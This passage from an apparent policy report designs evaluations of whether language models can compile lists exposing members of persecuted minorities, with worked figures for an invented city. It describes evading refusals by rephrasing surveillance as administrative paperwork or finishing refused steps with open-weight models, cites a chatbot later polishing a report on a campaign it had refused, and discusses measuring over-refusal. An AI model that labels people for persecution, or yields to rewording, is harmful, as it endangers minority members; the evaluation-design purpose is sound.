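| Final list | about 720 | about 1,060 | 40% |

The final list has about 1,780 names, and about 60% of those people are not members, although each step looks accurate on its own. The labels are right for 97.6% of the accounts, and 90% of the names are right. Some of the non-members may be reporters or neighbours who wrote about the movement. About 180 people on the list did not write any of the flagged accounts and are there only because the agent confused them with somebody else.

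Multiplying the scores for separate steps can also give the wrong total, because success at one step may affect success at the next. People who write openly about their faith may also write openly about their job and street. If that let the agent name 60% of the flagged members, the list would expose 960 members instead of 720.

A later step can also correct an earlier one. Once the agent has a name, it can check the surname or look for a picture of the person at a religious service. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the members on the list and removes 80% of the others. The list then has about 650 members and 210 other people, so about three-quarters of the people on it are members. An evaluator who tested the labelling only on posts would miss this improvement and underestimate how useful the model is to the police.

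Refusals can make a test of the whole chain understate the risk. If a model does four steps and refuses one, the test records a failure, but an attacker can do the missing step with something else. OpenAI notes that the people it bans may use different models at different points in their work. The evaluator should therefore run the chain again with an open-weight model doing whatever the tested model refused. Running each step with perfect input from the step before also helps, because it shows where most of the errors arise.

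A model may also miss the combined risk of the steps. Tsaprazlis and colleagues found that leading models systematically underestimate the privacy risk in an image when that risk comes from a combination of details. Their example is a photograph with a patient's wristband, a clinic room number and a distinctive treatment device, none of which identifies the patient on its own. If models make the same error across a series of requests, a model that checks each request separately may approve all five steps.

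### Counting everyone on the list

The invented list exposes 720 of the movement's 2,000 members (36%) and wrongly includes about 1,060 other people. An evaluation should count both groups, because the list harms both.

Combining these numbers into one score would hide important changes. If the specificity of the labelling rose from 98% to 99.5%, the number of people wrongly listed would fall from about 1,060 to 325, and the list's precision would rise from 40% to 69%. The police would have a better tool and would arrest fewer outsiders, but the 720 members on it would be no safer.

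The evaluation should also compare the number exposed with chance. If the police picked 1,780 of the 100,000 account owners at random, about 36 of them would be members. The model's list has 20 times as many.

The results should also include cost. Lermen and colleagues paid $1–4 for each attempt to name someone, so trying all 3,560 flagged accounts would cost between about $3,600 and $14,200, or $5–20 for each member exposed, excluding the cost of labelling. The previous section assumed that an investigator would cost $200 per attempt, which would bring the total to $712,000. If Axios' account of the religious affairs office is right, this kind of saving has already changed how at least one agency works.

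A small test can give only a rough estimate of how many people would be wrongly listed. If the test includes 500 non-members and the model wrongly flags 10 of them (2%), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.7%, or roughly 900 to 3,600 people in the invented city. With 10,000 non-members and the same 2% rate, the range would narrow to about 1,700 to 2,300 people.

Non-members who have nothing in common with the group are easy to exclude, so a realistic test also needs those whom a model is most likely to list by mistake: people who left the religion, scholars who study it, friends who attend its festivals and neighbours with similar surnames.

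### Invented groups, invented people and volunteers

The methods described earlier for getting known answers need changes here, because a file showing who belongs to a persecuted group is itself dangerous. Evaluators have at least three alternatives to labelling real strangers.

Evaluators can invent a group, with its own festivals, names and habits of speech, and give the model a description of it. This puts no real people at risk, and the evaluators can publish everything. The test measures whether a model can combine clues and whether it will sort people at all, but not what it already knows about real minorities. That knowledge can matter a great deal. In Dasanaike's Lebanese test, one model recognised nearly every Armenian Orthodox voter but only a third of the Greek Catholics.

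An evaluation can test a model's knowledge of real groups by using invented people who belong to them. But if a language model writes these people's posts, it may fill them with stereotypes that another model easily recognises, as happened with the altered faces in the study by Datta and colleagues. Members of the group could reduce this problem by writing or correcting the posts. The evaluators would also have to build a small private imitation of the web, with staff pages, local news and club results, so that an agent could find information about the invented people.

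As a compromise, Wen and Li based synthetic interviews on real people who had identified themselves online. That approach would suit this evaluation poorly. Someone who wrote about their career on Reddit has not agreed to appear in a test of identifying Baha'is, and the agent might connect that label with their real name.

Consenting volunteers give the most realistic results, because their names, their posts and the gaps in what they reveal are all real. But the members who volunteer are likely to be those who feel safest, such as people who have emigrated. An emigrant who posts under their own name is easier to find than someone hiding in the country the emigrant left.

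Volunteers cannot consent on behalf of their relatives. An agent that investigates a Uyghur in Canada may collect the names of cousins in Xinjiang, and its searches may send those names to outside companies. Evaluators could save copies of the volunteers' pages, remove information about relatives, and run the agent on the copies without access to the live web. They should also keep the list of volunteers separate from the results and delete it afterwards, because a government might try to steal it.

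The most sensible design is probably to run the whole chain on invented people and use a small number of volunteers to check whether the results are realistic. If a model labels 80% of the invented members correctly but only 50% of the volunteers, the invented posts are too easy.

### Languages and regions

An evaluation in English would miss much of the danger. *The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, covers the use of language models to monitor public opinion in the languages of China's minorities. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, an article in The Strategist about that report, adds that the Chinese government supports research on models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor and control online speech, including by people abroad.

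The person making the request and the people under surveillance often use different languages, so the test should too, for example with instructions in Chinese and posts in Uyghur. A model could read the posts badly, which would protect the people who wrote them for now, or read them well but refuse less often than it would in English. Only a test in both languages can distinguish these possibilities.

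Evaluators should choose places by risk of persecution, even where data is scarce. A sensible selection would include groups whose members are recognisable by their names, groups whose members are recognisable mainly by what they write, and groups that leave few signs of either kind, such as secret converts. Local researchers would need to check the material, since an outsider may not know which surname or greeting reveals a person's sect.

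### Requests that look like paperwork

The people OpenAI banned seldom made requests that sounded malicious. The Uyghur travel system was presented as a proposal for a "warning model", and the campaign against critics appeared in status reports that needed editing. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a request to draft a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send risk notifications. ChatGPT answered with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it.

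A model may refuse an openly hostile request but accept the same task when it looks like administrative work. In a related case, the user linked to Chinese police asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and it refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

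An evaluator can measure how much a model's refusals depend on the wording of a request by keeping the accounts and the task the same and changing only the stated purpose. In one version, the user says that the police will detain the people on the list. In the other, an official wants to complete a column in a residents' database. If the model exposes 2% of the group's members in the first version and 30% in the second, its refusals depend mostly on the wording.

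The set should also measure over-refusal by including requests with legitimate purposes, such as one from a health service that wants to translate leaflets for speakers of a minority language like Uyghur. Many of these purposes do not require labelling each named person. The health service needs to know how many Uyghur speakers live in a district, so a good answer could give the total and leave out the names.

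### What to record and who should see it

Scoring only the final answer is not enough, because Wen and Li found that agents that withhold a name have often already retrieved it. An agent compiling a list may also write labels into a spreadsheet or program along the way. Evaluators should keep the agent's searches, the pages it opened and every file it created, and count a group member as exposed if the name and the label appear together in anything the user could read.

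Some results would help a persecutor more than anyone else. A public table of which models are best at recognising Uyghurs would show a persecutor which model to choose, and a table of the languages in which models rarely refuse would show which language to ask in. Even the raw answers are hazardous, since somebody could use them to train a small model to sort people in the same way, as Dasanaike did with American voters.

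Evaluators could publish the method, the tests on invented groups and broad results, such as whether a model passed. They could share the rest with the developer and a few outside researchers under an agreement about storage and deletion. Everyone else would have to trust the evaluators about the unpublished evidence, so it would help if a second team with the same access repeated the test and published its own verdict.

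### Thresholds for safeguards

A threshold is a test result that commits a developer to act, usually by adding safeguards before releasing a model. A developer could base the threshold on the number of group members the model exposes or on its uplift over people using ordinary tools. Uplift better reflects how much harm the model adds, but measuring it would mean paying a team of analysts to go through thousands of accounts.

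The following rule, with purely illustrative numbers, shows how a threshold might work. The developer first tests a version of the model that does not refuse. If that version exposes more than 10% of any group's members for less than $50 each, the developer must add safeguards. The developer must then show that the protected version exposes less than 1%, however the user words the request. The model in the invented city, which exposed 36% of the members at a naming cost of $5–20 each, would probably need safeguards.

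The rule applies to each group separately because an average would hide the risk to the people in most danger. It doesn't require high precision, since the governments that bought Uyghur alarms accepted many errors. But it needs some minimum, because otherwise a model that listed the whole city would count as exposing every member while giving the police no information. The evaluator could count a list only if members are, say, five times as common on it as in the population.

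Chance affects the measured rate at both stages. If a model exposes 14 of 200 invented members, the measured rate is 7%, but the true rate could be above 11%, so the developer could not be confident that it is under the 10% limit. To show that a protected model exposes less than 1% of members, the developer would need to test about 300 and find that the model exposes none of them.

List-making should be easier to detect than stalking, because a stalker may need only a few answers, while anyone who labels 100,000 accounts has to send a very large number of similar requests. A company can look for that pattern. It could also check who its customers are before it lets them process personal data in such volumes. Market researchers send similar requests, however, so volume alone would not prove bad intent.

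### Whether safety frameworks should name this harm

Leading developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for before releasing a model. The three tracked in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most powerful models must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

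Neither list includes finding members of a group to persecute them. Under the EU code, developers should also consider risks to fundamental rights, which would give them a reason to test for this use, but the code does not specifically mention it. Developers revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

The Strategist argues that "AI safety" should include safety from authoritarian abuse. The documented cases support this, since they show that people working for governments want help with such abuse and sometimes get it. Exposure is also hard to undo, because a company that withdraws a model can't take back a list the police already have.

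The frameworks usually focus on the most powerful models, which could be a mistake for this harm. Only one case in Anthropic's report used its strongest classes of model, Fable and Mythos, and that case involved copying a model's abilities. Sorting posts and writing files on people are fairly easy tasks, so a threshold that applied only to new frontier models would miss cheaper models that already do them.

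The main objection to building this evaluation is that states gain too little from the models to justify the effort. They have registers, informers and cameras, and can buy much of what they lack. For example, Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* examines a product that tracks people using location data from advertising. Its customers include El Salvador's national police and the US military. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, and the Chinese police could use open-weight models for much of their other work.

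This objection is a strong reason to doubt that one company's refusals can stop a rich state, but a weaker reason not to measure the harm. A state with plenty of data may still lack people to read it, which is why the example of the religious affairs office matters. Poorer governments and militias have fewer alternatives. A test could also show developers of open-weight models what a model can do before they release it, while they can still change it.

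A second objection is that the same skills help the persecuted. OSINT Field Notes, a newsletter for investigators, describes an inquiry into the killing of at least 1,840 civilians in Burkina Faso between January 2023 and August 2025. The investigators combined 450 interviews with satellite images and videos, and used their own language model to sort through tens of thousands of videos. Proving persecution can require showing which group the victims belonged to, so a model that refused every question about ethnicity would make that evidence harder to collect.

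Investigators like these can run their own model, as this team did, but a small local organization may depend on a commercial chatbot. Safeguards triggered by bulk lists of living people with their group and address would interfere less with such work than a ban on the subject.

The hardest objection to answer completely is that the test itself is dangerous. A team that works out how to find the members of a hidden minority has done part of the persecutor's research, even if every person in the test is invented. Somebody could leak the method, or a developer could train a model on the test material and make it better at the task. But if nobody studies the subject, members of a minority cannot find out how much their posts and photographs expose them.

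Because of these risks, it is better to start with invented groups and people. Tests on them can show whether a model will assemble such a list and whether its safeguards prevent it. Tests on real groups would then be necessary only for models that do well on the invented ones, and only in the languages and places where somebody is likely to use the list.
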